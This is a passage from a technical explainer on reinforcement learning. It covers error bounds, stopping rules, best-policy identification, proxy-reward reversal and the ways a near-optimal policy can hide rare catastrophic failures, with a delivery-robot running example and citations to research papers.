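1. Let a be the optimal action in s and b the greedy one. The values of the next states are off by at most e, so each action's score is off by at most γe. Since b has at least as high a score as a, its true value Q*(s, b) is at most 2γe below Q*(s, a).
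2. After taking b, the agent continues with the greedy policy instead of the optimal one. This costs at most L from the next state onwards, which discounting reduces to γL.
3. The loss in s is therefore at most 2γe + γL. This is true of every state, including the one where the loss equals L, so L ≤ 2γe + γL.

Solving for L gives

L ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

Singh and Yee (1994) published this bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* to address the worry that small errors from function approximation might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Bertsekas had proved a slightly weaker version in 1987. If the agent instead picks the action with the highest value in an approximate Q-function, the bound is 2e/(1 − γ), as the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show. The factor γ disappears from the numerator because the errors now affect the compared values directly.

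With γ = 0.9, the first bound is 18e, so guaranteeing a policy within 0.1 of optimal requires an e of at most 0.0056. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and V starts at zero, the initial error is at most 10, and each sweep of value iteration multiplies it by 0.9 or less. After 72 sweeps, the error is below 0.0056.

The bound gets weaker quickly as the horizon grows. Rawat notes that with γ = 0.99, a value error of 1% allows a policy error of up to 198%. If returns lie between 0 and 100, a value error of 1 allows a loss of up to 198, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the loss can never exceed 100.

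Losses as large as the bound are possible. Suppose that in state A the agent can "leave", which gives a reward of 0 and ends in a state B where nothing more happens, or "stay", which gives a reward slightly above −1.8 and leads back to A. Both states have a true value of 0, since the best choice is to leave. If γ = 0.9 and V is off by 1 in each state, at +1 for A and −1 for B, staying scores just above −0.9 and leaving scores −0.9. The agent therefore stays forever, losing almost 1.8 at every step and almost 18 in total after discounting.

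A policy with near-optimal return can also fail at the task. Singh and Yee give the example of an agent whose only objective is reaching a goal. If the goal is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, its discounted value with γ = 0.9 is about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches it is still 0.01-optimal. An ε-optimal policy may also cause a rare catastrophe, which the next section covers.

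### When to stop value iteration

The error e cannot serve as a stopping rule because computing it requires V*. The change between sweeps can. Suppose that the latest sweep changed no entry by more than c. Later sweeps would change the entries by at most γc, γ²c and so on, which adds up to γc/(1 − γ), so V* lies within that distance of the current table. Repeating the argument with sweeps that evaluate the current greedy policy shows that this policy's true value function lies within the same distance. The policy therefore loses at most 2γc/(1 − γ). Mansour (1999), in *Correctness of Value Iteration Algorithm*, states the resulting rule: stop when

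c < ε(1 − γ) / (2γ)

and the greedy policy is ε-optimal from every state.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is again 0.0056. The first sweep changes each entry by at most 1, and this maximum is multiplied by 0.9 with each later sweep, so the rule stops training within 51 sweeps. That is fewer than the 72 sweeps above because the new argument compares the policy's own value function with the table, instead of assuming the worst about how errors affect the policy.

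Even 51 sweeps may be unnecessary. A sweep that raises every entry of V by the same amount doesn't change which action is best. A variant in *Computational complexity of value iteration* therefore measures the difference between the largest and smallest change in a sweep. In the earlier one-state task where every reward is 1, this difference is zero from the first sweep, but the ordinary rule still requires all 51.

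Both rules' guarantees require γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the ordinary rule may never stop training. For example, suppose each step towards a goal in an endless corridor costs 1, and V starts at zero. After k sweeps, the estimated cost is correct for positions up to k steps from the goal, but is k for all positions farther out. Every position eventually gets the right value, but each sweep changes the estimates for the distant positions by 1.

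In *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) study when such a rule stops. They check the changes only on a chosen set of states and let the permitted change depend on the state. They prove that, under conditions a designer can test before running the algorithm, value iteration stops after finitely many sweeps and a suitable rule yields a policy that steers the system towards its target and keeps it nearby. Their bounds on the policy's loss stay finite at γ = 1. The results cover known, deterministic systems and assume each sweep is exact.

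### Optimal policies from inaccurate values

The greedy policy is optimal once every estimate is off by less than half the action gap, which can happen long before the values settle. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the best action's value exceeds that of every inferior action by at least 1 in every state. Value iteration on Q then yields an optimal policy from sweep 29 onwards, although some estimates may still be off by as much as 0.47 at that sweep.

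Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a task with 500 states in a row and γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the largest error in the values had shrunk in proportion to γᵏ, and the average loss of the greedy policy roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). A tenfold reduction took about 45 sweeps for the value error and 24 for the policy's loss. For tasks with two actions, Farahmand also proved a bound in which the loss shrinks faster than the value error when small action gaps are rare. Kolomeytsev later derived a similar bound for deep V-learning.

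This explains why agents often do better than the general bound suggests, but it does not help decide when to stop training, because the gaps are differences between entries of Q*, which the learner does not know. Mansour likewise notes that the policy returned by value iteration may be optimal, but that one cannot know this in advance.

### Stopping with sampled data

When updates use samples instead of exact sweeps, a small change between updates is not evidence that the estimate is accurate, because a small step size also produces small changes. Consider the earlier one-state task with γ = 0.99, a step size of 1/t and an estimate that starts at zero. After 1,000 updates, the estimate changes by less than 0.001 per update but is still about 93 too low.

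A valid rule therefore needs a statistical bound on the error. The sample sizes in earlier sections do provide one, but they are set for the hardest possible task. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound from the data instead. Their procedure, EmpIRE, first addresses the value function of a fixed policy. The user chooses a target error ε and an acceptable failure probability δ, and the procedure then works in epochs:

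1. Collect new samples until the main dataset is about twice as large as in the previous epoch, and add to two small held-out datasets.
2. Estimate the value function from the main dataset, using a method that adapts to the difficulty of the task.
3. Estimate how much the Bellman targets vary from sample to sample. Use the held-out data to estimate how this noise accumulates over later steps.
4. Convert the result into an upper bound on the largest error in any state. The main term is proportional to the estimated noise divided by √n, where n is the number of samples.
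5. Stop if the bound is below ε. Otherwise, start the next epoch.

Checking repeatedly creates a risk of stopping on a lucky result. If 20 independent checks each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. EmpIRE halves the permitted failure probability in every epoch, so the total stays below δ no matter how many epochs it runs. It also needs few checks because the dataset doubles each time.

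The bound also contains terms proportional to 1/n. One of them depends on the largest possible difference between a reward and its average, and the user has to supply this difference. This term keeps the bound valid even if the data contain no extreme outcomes. For the robot's short route, the difference is about 100,000, and this term alone would require well over half a million samples for a target error of 1.

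Khamaru and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, EmpIRE stops with an error of at most ε. Up to constants and logarithms, it uses no more samples than a method that could use its true error to stop at the right moment. They tested it on a two-state task in which the agent earns 1 per step until it moves permanently to a second state, where it earns slightly less. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.99 in the second state, the states' values are 99.75 and 99, so the timing of the move hardly matters and the targets vary little. The worst-case formula, 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), requires 100 million samples for ε = 0.1. For discount factors near 0.99, EmpIRE stopped after roughly a thousandth of the worst-case number of samples. Its true error was consistently far below its own bound, so it could have stopped even earlier.

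The saving is this large only because the task was designed to be easy. It would be much smaller in a task where good and bad luck lead to very different values.

Khamaru and colleagues extend the procedure to Q*. The exact difficulty of estimating Q* depends on all the optimal policies, which can't be determined from the data, so they use a simpler, more conservative estimate of the noise. The resulting bound on the error in the Q-values must be multiplied by 2/(1 − γ) to bound how far the policy's value is from optimal. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a policy within 1 of optimal requires Q-values within 0.005 of Q*.

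Both versions assume the learner can sample every state, or every state-action pair, at will. This is possible in a simulator that can start in any state, but not with a robot that has to travel to each one.

### Identifying the best policy

A learner often doesn't need to estimate every value accurately. In best-policy identification, it only has to return an optimal or ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm for this problem uses a sampling rule to choose what to try next, a stopping rule to determine when to stop, and a third rule to choose which policy to return.

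In *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021) derive the minimum number of samples needed to identify the optimal policy for a particular task, assuming there is only one. The learner has to rule out every alternative MDP in which a different policy would be optimal. How fast it can do so depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average evidence one sample provides for the true MDP over the alternative.

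The delivery robot's short route would be the better one if its crash probability were below 1/100,000 instead of 1/10,000. The KL divergence between these two probabilities is about 0.00014 per trip. For the robot to be right with 95% probability in either case, the theorem requires total evidence of 2.65, which takes at least about 19,000 trips on the short route on average. Trips on the long route provide no evidence for this comparison.

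Finding the best allocation of samples in a larger task is a hard optimisation problem. Al Marjani and Proutiere replace it with an explicit approximation, which depends on the action gaps and on how much the value of the next state varies. Their algorithm follows that allocation and stops when it has enough evidence. An adaptive algorithm can still be impractical, however. They point out that BESPOKE, an earlier adaptive method, begins with a very large fixed number of samples. For a task with 10 states, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, its formula gives about 1.5 billion samples of every state-action pair before it starts adapting.

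Like EmpIRE, these two methods can sample any pair. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, instead consider a learner that must start every episode in the same state. Some earlier algorithms for this setting compare all deterministic policies, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰ in a task with 10 states, two actions and 10 steps. Kone and Jamieson's algorithm avoids this comparison. After each episode, it computes the best policy for its current estimate of the MDP. It then draws random MDPs that are plausible given the data until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal, and it uses that MDP to direct exploration. For tasks with a unique best policy, the number of episodes it needs is optimal in the limit as δ goes to zero. The guarantee covers only the fixed starting state.

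Identifying a good policy takes many more episodes when the objective gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the return. A negative β penalises low returns more than the ordinary average. For small ε, any algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to exp(|β|G) on the hardest tasks, where G is the largest return possible in one episode. With β = −1 and G = 10, this factor is about 22,000. In the paper's hard examples for negative β, failures occur roughly once in exp(|β|G) episodes, and the learner has to see enough of them to compare the policies.

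When G equals the number of steps, the best earlier guarantee contained the square of this exponential factor, which would be nearly 500 million in the example. Essakine and Vernade remove the extra factor with tighter error bounds and a new stopping rule. The remaining factor comes from the objective, so no algorithm can avoid it.

### A certificate for policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods need a different test because the size of the gradient does not show how good the policy is. Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods*, propose the advantage gap g(s), the largest advantage of any action in state s. They prove that

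g(s) ≤ V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ maxₛ′ g(s′) / (1 − γ)

If no action in any state has an advantage above 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the policy is within 0.1 of optimal from every state. The delivery robot's gradient is the same whether it takes the long route 99% or 1% of the time, but its advantage gap is 0.09 in the first case and 8.91 in the second. In this one-step task, the gap is exactly how far the policy falls short of optimal.

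When the advantages are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them from samples. Ju and Lan prove that these estimates become accurate in every state when there are finitely many states and actions. They warn that computing the gap accurately may be intractable when states and actions are continuous. A network's estimate of its own advantages is no substitute, because the network may be wrong in exactly the states where the gap is large.

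### Plateaus and best checkpoints

Deep reinforcement learning usually relies on cruder stopping rules. Developers stop training when the learning curve flattens or the computing budget runs out, and often keep the saved version of the network (checkpoint) with the highest evaluation score. Ju and Lan observe that practitioners judge the result against competing algorithms, a human baseline or some other threshold, often with only three to five training runs. They note that such comparisons provide no certificate of optimality.

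A flat curve shows that the average return is no longer rising by more than the noise in the evaluation. The policy may be nearly optimal, or it may still be improving slowly towards a better one, as in Mei and colleagues' example with three actions.

Keeping the best checkpoint also biases the reported score upward. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true average return of 100, and returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 20. If the developer tests each checkpoint on 25 episodes, each score has a standard error of 4. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 109 on average. The extra 9 points are luck and would disappear in a new test. Q-learning's maximum over noisy estimates is too high for the same reason, and so is the score of the best of several training runs.

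Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this bias. Selecting a checkpoint still makes sense when the checkpoints really differ, as they can when the greedy policy keeps switching. But the new score only estimates the average return from the tested starting states, not the distance from the optimum. It can also miss rare losses. A checkpoint that sends the robot down the short route has a 99.75% chance of completing 25 trips without a crash, in which case it would score 10 and beat a checkpoint that takes the safe route and scores 9.

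### Stopping because the reward is wrong

Stopping early to save time or data is a compromise. Designers can also do it deliberately when the reward is only a proxy for what they want, because training may improve the true outcome at first and later make it worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the reversal geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They represent each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces. Expected return is a linear function on this solid, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both returns.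 Eventually the policy reaches a face, for example because the frequency of some action has fallen to zero. It then has to move along the face, which may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return.

This gives a stopping rule for designers who know the largest possible angle between the true and proxy rewards. If that angle is 30 degrees, training has to stop once the policy moves at more than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction, because the true return could then be falling. Beyond 60 degrees, the proxy return rises at less than half the rate it would if the policy moved straight along the proxy's direction.

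The rule provably avoids the reversal, but Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose a lot of reward and that the quantities it uses take a lot of computation. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. The reader gave the example of an agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game. At first, training also makes the agent more likely to fall into the first pit, so it does better under a reward for falling into pits. To avoid doing worse under that second reward later, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. Another participant answered that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so different from the proxy, but conceded that finding such a limit is an open problem.

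A more basic objection was that the rule treats the proxy as an approximation of the true reward. If the proxy reward is within x of the true reward for every state and action, any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most x/(1 − γ), so the best policy for the proxy loses at most 2x/(1 − γ). In the well-known failures, however, the proxy breaks down completely in some situations. A bounty on dead snakes, for example, led people to farm snakes. One author replied that the paper's angle gives equal weight to all state-action pairs, so a proxy that matches the true reward only under ordinary behaviour can count as far away. This makes the rule safer in principle but harder to apply, because the designer has to know how good the proxy is in situations that have not yet occurred.

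### Do limit theorems describe unfinished training?

Developers of large networks usually stop training well before convergence because going further would not be worth the computation. Researchers disagree about whether theorems about the limit of training are informative about such systems.

Some argue that the limit of training shows what training pushes towards, which is an agent that keeps only what helps it earn reward. A chess endgame table, which lists the best move for every position with few pieces, plays perfectly without any concept that a human player would recognise. On this view, anything else an agent has learned is left over from its starting point, and more training would gradually remove it. A small model trained for a long time on one narrow task might get close to this limit.

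Critics reply that much of a real system's behavior comes from what remains of the initial network after training. A large pretrained model that controls a robot would probably never train on that task for long enough to lose its general knowledge, and some defenders of the limit argument agree. Predicting how such a system behaves requires knowing how its training process changes its initial network over the updates it actually receives, which can't be learned from a theorem whose conclusion is the same for every initial network.

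The finite-time results support the critics, at least in their objection to using the limit as a general description. For example, Chang and Bansal's slower algorithm was certain to converge but had still learned nothing about the starting state when their test ended. The tests based on changes between sweeps and on advantage gaps avoid the dispute because they apply to the current policy, however long it has trained. But they require checking every state, which is rarely possible outside small tasks.

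## How can a rare transition hide a catastrophic failure in a nearly optimal policy?

Even a check of every state would not rule out a catastrophe, because it measures expected return. The delivery robot makes a choice in only one state. The long route is worth 9, while the short route earns 10 but causes a crash on one trip in 10,000. If a crash costs C, the short route is worth 10 − C/10,000. Depending on C, the robot may take it for three different reasons:

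| Cost of a crash | Value of the short route | Compared with the long route | Why the robot may take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9 better | It is the optimal choice |
| 20,000 | 8 | 1 worse | A guarantee of ε = 1 permits it |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9 worse | The training data may contain no crash |

With a crash penalty of 1,000, the optimal policy still crashes occasionally. A company that makes 2,000 deliveries a day would have a crash about every five days, even if training converged perfectly. If the company considers every crash unacceptable, its reward function is wrong, and more data will not fix it.

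With a crash penalty of 20,000, the long route is better, but a policy that always takes the short route is still within 1 of the optimum. A stricter guarantee reduces the crashes in proportion. With ε = 0.1, the robot can take the short route on at most a tenth of its trips.

If the penalty for a crash is 100,000, a robot that always takes the short route falls far outside a guarantee of ε = 1. But the robot has to learn this from its own trips. If it tries the short route 5,000 times, the probability that it never crashes is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. Every trip then returns 10, so the robot estimates the route's value at 10 and prefers it. A single crash would make the average −10 instead, and every possible average is off from the true value by at least 10.

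Training several times and keeping the best run makes the mistake more likely. In five independent runs, each with 5,000 trips on the short route, the chance that at least one run has no crash is 99%, and that run has the highest measured return.

### What a crash-free record shows

If the true crash rate is p, the probability of N trips without a crash is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. N trips without a crash therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 3/N. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule because some were reporting operations with no complications. They give it for samples of more than 30 patients.

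After 5,000 crash-free trips, the upper limit on the crash rate is one in 1,667 trips, six times the true rate. If the penalty for a crash is 100,000, the short route is better only if the robot crashes less than once in 100,000 trips. Showing that takes 300,000 trips without a crash. In general, for a penalty of C, the robot needs about 3C crash-free trips. The rule assumes that the trips are independent and that conditions stay the same.

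The usual way to report uncertainty, an average with its standard error, fails here because all 5,000 returns are exactly 10. Their standard deviation is zero, so the confidence interval has no width. Khamaru and colleagues' stopping procedure avoids this by requiring the user to supply the most a reward can deviate from its average.

The robot could instead treat the upper limit as the true crash rate. After 5,000 clean trips it would then value the short route at −50, but it would give the same value to a route where crashes are impossible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with prior knowledge. Suppose similar routes have had one crash in 10,000 trips. Adding the 5,000 clean trips makes one crash in 15,000, which puts the short route's value at about 3.3,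 so the robot would take the long route despite never having seen a crash on the short one. If the earlier record were one crash in a million trips, the value would be 9.9 and the robot would take the short route.

### Why good coverage does not reveal a rare outcome

The number of steps Q-learning needs depends on μ_min, the fraction of time the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair. If the robot alternates between its two routes, μ_min is 1/2, the highest value possible with two pairs. The robot crashes only once in 20,000 trips on average, but this rarity doesn't lower μ_min, which depends on how often the robot takes the short route and not on how those trips end.

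A missing action is easier to notice because anyone can count how often each action appears in a log, whereas counting cannot reveal an outcome that has not occurred yet.

The theorem remains correct because its bound depends on the range of the rewards, which includes the rare loss. Chen and colleagues state the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, so to apply it to other rewards, we divide the rewards and the error by the range. Without crashes, the robot's rewards lie between 0 and 10, so an error of 1 becomes 0.1 and the factor 1/ε² in the bound is 100. With a crash that costs 100,000, the same error becomes 0.00001 and the factor is 10 billion. One rare outcome of one action therefore multiplies the amount of data required by 100 million.

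Choosing the right route takes far fewer trips than the worst-case bound. In 30,000 trips on the short route, the robot crashes at least once with probability 95%, and even a single crash lowers the average to 6.7. The worst-case bound is higher because it is for estimating values accurately, not just choosing correctly, and because it also covers tasks in which huge losses are common. But calculating that 30,000 trips are enough requires knowing the crash rate.

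A different quantity, p_min, does describe rare outcomes. It is the smallest positive probability of any transition in the task. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) use it in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* to analyse an agent that maximises the worst possible return. With S states and A actions, such an agent needs on the order of SA/p_min samples, and they prove that on some tasks no algorithm can do better. For the robot, that is 20,000 trips before constants and logarithms. The formula does not include the horizon or ε, because the agent only has to see the worst outcome of each action once, but it does depend on p_min, which the learner does not know.

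### How a learner forgets its failures

A learner can lose what it learned from a crash, even if it stores its estimates in a table. Suppose the robot uses a constant step size of 0.1. A crash with a penalty of 100,000 lowers its estimate for the short route from 10 to −9,990. Each crash-free trip on that route then closes a tenth of the gap. After 88 such trips, the estimate is back above 9 and the robot prefers the short route again. A step size of 1/n prevents this because it gives every trip equal weight.

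A neural network can forget what it learned about the route without retrying it, since updates for other states also change the shared weights. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes the resulting cycle in deep Q-networks. As the policy improves, it fails less often, and new transitions push the old failures out of the replay buffer. Training then stops correcting the estimates for dangerous states, and those estimates drift until the policy fails again. Keeping all past experience does not fully solve the problem, because failures become a shrinking share of the data.

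If the delivery robot takes the short route on 5% of trips, a buffer of a million trips contains five crashes on average. If each update uses a random batch of 32 trips, about one update in 6,250 includes a crash.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hill that rises to the right earns more per turn the higher it stands. Each move shifts the player by 1% of the hill's width, plus random noise, and going over either edge ends the game. A good policy goes right when the player is low and left when it is near the upper edge. The deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began to move right all the time. The researchers had designed the reward to encourage this by making it rise all the way to the edge. But the network also kept failing at a constant rate on Cart-Pole, a standard task with no such slope.

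Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states that came just before it in a separate buffer and never discards them. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this buffer and half from safe states. The Q-learning target for a transition to state s′ then becomes

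r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F is the fear model's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a warning five moves ahead sometimes came too late to save the pole, so they extended the range to 20. On the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

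Lipton and colleagues also proved that the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if the optimal policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy is in a dangerous state with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε, which is 0.005 for λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes.

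Agents can forget even without a replay buffer. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes experiments with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns only from recent experience. In one, a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action. The agent then trained without blocking, and although it was penalized for catastrophes, it never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered the game Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The rate of catastrophes fell only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero. Freezing a policy this way stops the forgetting, but it also preserves any errors the policy has at that moment.

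More recent experiments show the buffer's role directly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park in simulated perpendicular spaces, then changed the angle of the spaces every 500,000 steps. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill as soon as the angle changed. Soft actor-critic (SAC), with a replay buffer of a million transitions, kept it until about step 1.25 million, shortly after the buffer began to discard the old data. The old data disappeared here because the task changed, whereas in Lipton and colleagues' account they disappear because the policy improves.

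When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four kinds of space at random, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on it alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four skills. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, helped only a little. PPO's success rate on earlier tasks still fell by 0.76 on average in the best setting, compared with 0.90 without the method. Enlarging the buffer helped only up to a point in the Q-learning experiments of *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), where small buffers led to severe and unstable forgetting but intermediate sizes worked better than the largest ones.

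### When a failure is irreversible

So far, the robot has been able to keep learning after a crash. If a crash destroys it, learning by trial and error conflicts with the convergence theorem, which requires Q-learning to try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that keeps trying the short route will eventually crash and never return to the depot.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it causes a loss that grows in proportion to the time horizon. Suppose in one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where all future rewards are 0. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't initially know which environment it is in can't safely find out, so no algorithm can do well in both.

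Most guarantees exclude this problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps, and others assume that the agent is reset after each episode. A third group compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so a wrecked robot counts as optimal because no action would help it. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

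Kosoy's solution is an advisor to whom the agent can delegate an action. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value, and that in every state it has at least some small probability of choosing the best action. The algorithm works as follows:

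1. At the start of each interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and plan to follow its optimal policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, let the advisor act and observe what it does.
4. Update the probabilities, and discard hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

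For a discount factor γ close to 1, the total loss is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 million steps would delegate about 100 times and lose about 1% of the possible reward. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, and the bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible loss.

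The condition on the advisor is also strict. A 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent destruction lowers long-run value, so an advisor who even occasionally takes the short route violates the condition. The method passes knowledge of the danger from the advisor to the robot, but it can't help if the advisor has driven the short route 5,000 times without an accident and considers it safe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent with an advisor either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also shows that if the advisor's policy is simple enough to learn, and its choice in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, then the total added risk of catastrophe and the rate of questions can both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

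Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states. They object that an agent could eventually ask about every state in Kosoy's finite set. But Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, while theirs only approaches the advisor's performance. Their bound on the average loss also shrinks slowly when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

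### Larger penalties and constraints

An obvious response is to increase the penalty for a crash. When the penalty is 1,000, the robot crashes because the short route is optimal despite the risk. Raising the penalty above 10,000 fixes this by making the long route optimal. A higher penalty also helps when the guarantee is too loose. With ε = 1, the robot may take the short route on at most one trip in nine if the penalty is 100,000, and on at most one in 99 if it is a million.

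A larger penalty does not change the behavior of a robot that has never crashed, because the penalty does not appear in its data. The robot still has a 61% chance of completing 5,000 trips without a crash. Each tenfold increase in the penalty also multiplies the data required by the worst-case bound by 100. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore stops the robot from accepting crashes that appear in its data, but it may still risk crashing if its data contain none.

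A large penalty does not prevent forgetting either, because it has no effect once the failures have left the replay buffer. It can also make an agent too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that overestimate risk after early failures and stop exploring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023), a PPO agent's success rate fell from 73% to 22% in a more cluttered scene. When an object blocked the way, the agent apparently tended to rotate in place until time ran out.

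A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and sets a separate limit on crashes, such as an average of one per 100,000 trips. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the best policy under this limit takes the short route on 10% of trips, and a limit of zero rules the route out. The algorithm must also enforce the limit precisely, because allowing even one extra crash per 10,000 trips would let the robot take the short route every time.

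A constraint on the observed crash rate fails in the same way as a larger penalty, because a crash-free record appears to satisfy any limit. The robot could instead apply the limit to the upper bound on the crash rate, 3/N. It would then need 300,000 crash-free trips before using the short route freely. At the true crash rate, it would crash about 30 times in that many trips. This protects the robot but also keeps it off safe routes that it has not tested enough.

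Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that existing algorithms can guarantee that they satisfy unknown constraints only if the agent already knows a policy that satisfies them with room to spare, periodically returns to a starting state, and observes the safety costs. The long route meets the first requirement, but a robot destroyed in a crash can't return to the depot.

Constraints do not prevent forgetting either. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), constrained methods had lower safety costs than ordinary PPO but forgot more than methods designed to retain old skills. Those retention methods had higher safety costs. Combining the two approaches produced the lowest safety costs but lost some reward.

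### Risk-sensitive objectives

Like the entropic risk measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives bad outcomes extra weight. It is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. With τ = 1%, the worst 100 of every 10,000 trips on the short route include the one crash, so the route's CVaR is

10 − C/100

The short route's CVaR is 0 for a crash penalty of 1,000, −190 for 20,000 and −990 for 100,000. The long route always returns 9, so its CVaR is 9. The long route therefore scores higher on this objective at all three penalties, by at least 9, which is far larger than ε = 1.

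Calculating these figures requires the true crash probability. Deng and colleagues explain that CVaR equals an ordinary average in which each outcome's weight can increase by a factor of at most 1/τ. For the short route, τ = 1% has the same effect as a penalty 100 times as large. If the robot has seen no crash, the observed crash frequency is zero, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at zero. The estimated CVaR of the short route is then 10, so the robot takes it.

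A smaller τ also requires more data. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that the unavoidable loss during learning grows in proportion to 1/√τ. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1/τ times as many episodes, or 100 times as many for τ = 1%.

Their result concerns the CVaR of the total return, which can be acceptable even when a policy enters a dangerous state. Iterated CVaR applies the same measure at every step, which favors more cautious policies. For this version, Deng and colleagues' lower and upper bounds grow roughly like 1/τ and 1/τ² when τ is small. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to exploration, because a very cautious agent has to visit critical states that are hard to reach.

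In the extreme case, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome and ignores its probability. The robot then rejects the short route once it has seen a crash, but it can also make absurd choices. Suppose the long route has a one-in-a-billion chance of the same crash. Its worst outcome is then 9 − C, compared with 10 − C for the short route, so the robot prefers the short route even though a crash is 100,000 times as likely there.

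### Replaying rare events more often

Oversampling draws failures from the replay buffer more often than uniform sampling would. If the algorithm corrects for the extra draws, its target values stay the same, so the robot still takes the short route despite the penalty of 1,000 for a crash. Without the correction, drawing crashes 20 times as often has roughly the same effect as making the penalty 20 times as large. The robot would then avoid the short route, but its estimated values would be distorted.

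Oversampling is most useful against forgetting, although the evidence is mixed. Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often and found no improvement over the ordinary deep Q-network. They suspect that the agent also needs a warning about the states that come before a catastrophe.

In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022), agents with an ordinary replay buffer learned a course with spikes to avoid and then forgot it, even when the buffer favoured transitions with large prediction errors. An agent that kept encounters with the spikes in a separate table continued to improve. The suggested explanation is that new experience, which contains fewer and fewer such encounters, could not push the old ones out of the separate table.

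For the robot with a crash cost of 100,000, such a table would preserve the first crash. In the 61% of cases where 5,000 trips contain no crash, the table is empty, and the developer has to find the failure another way, such as by deliberately searching for it.

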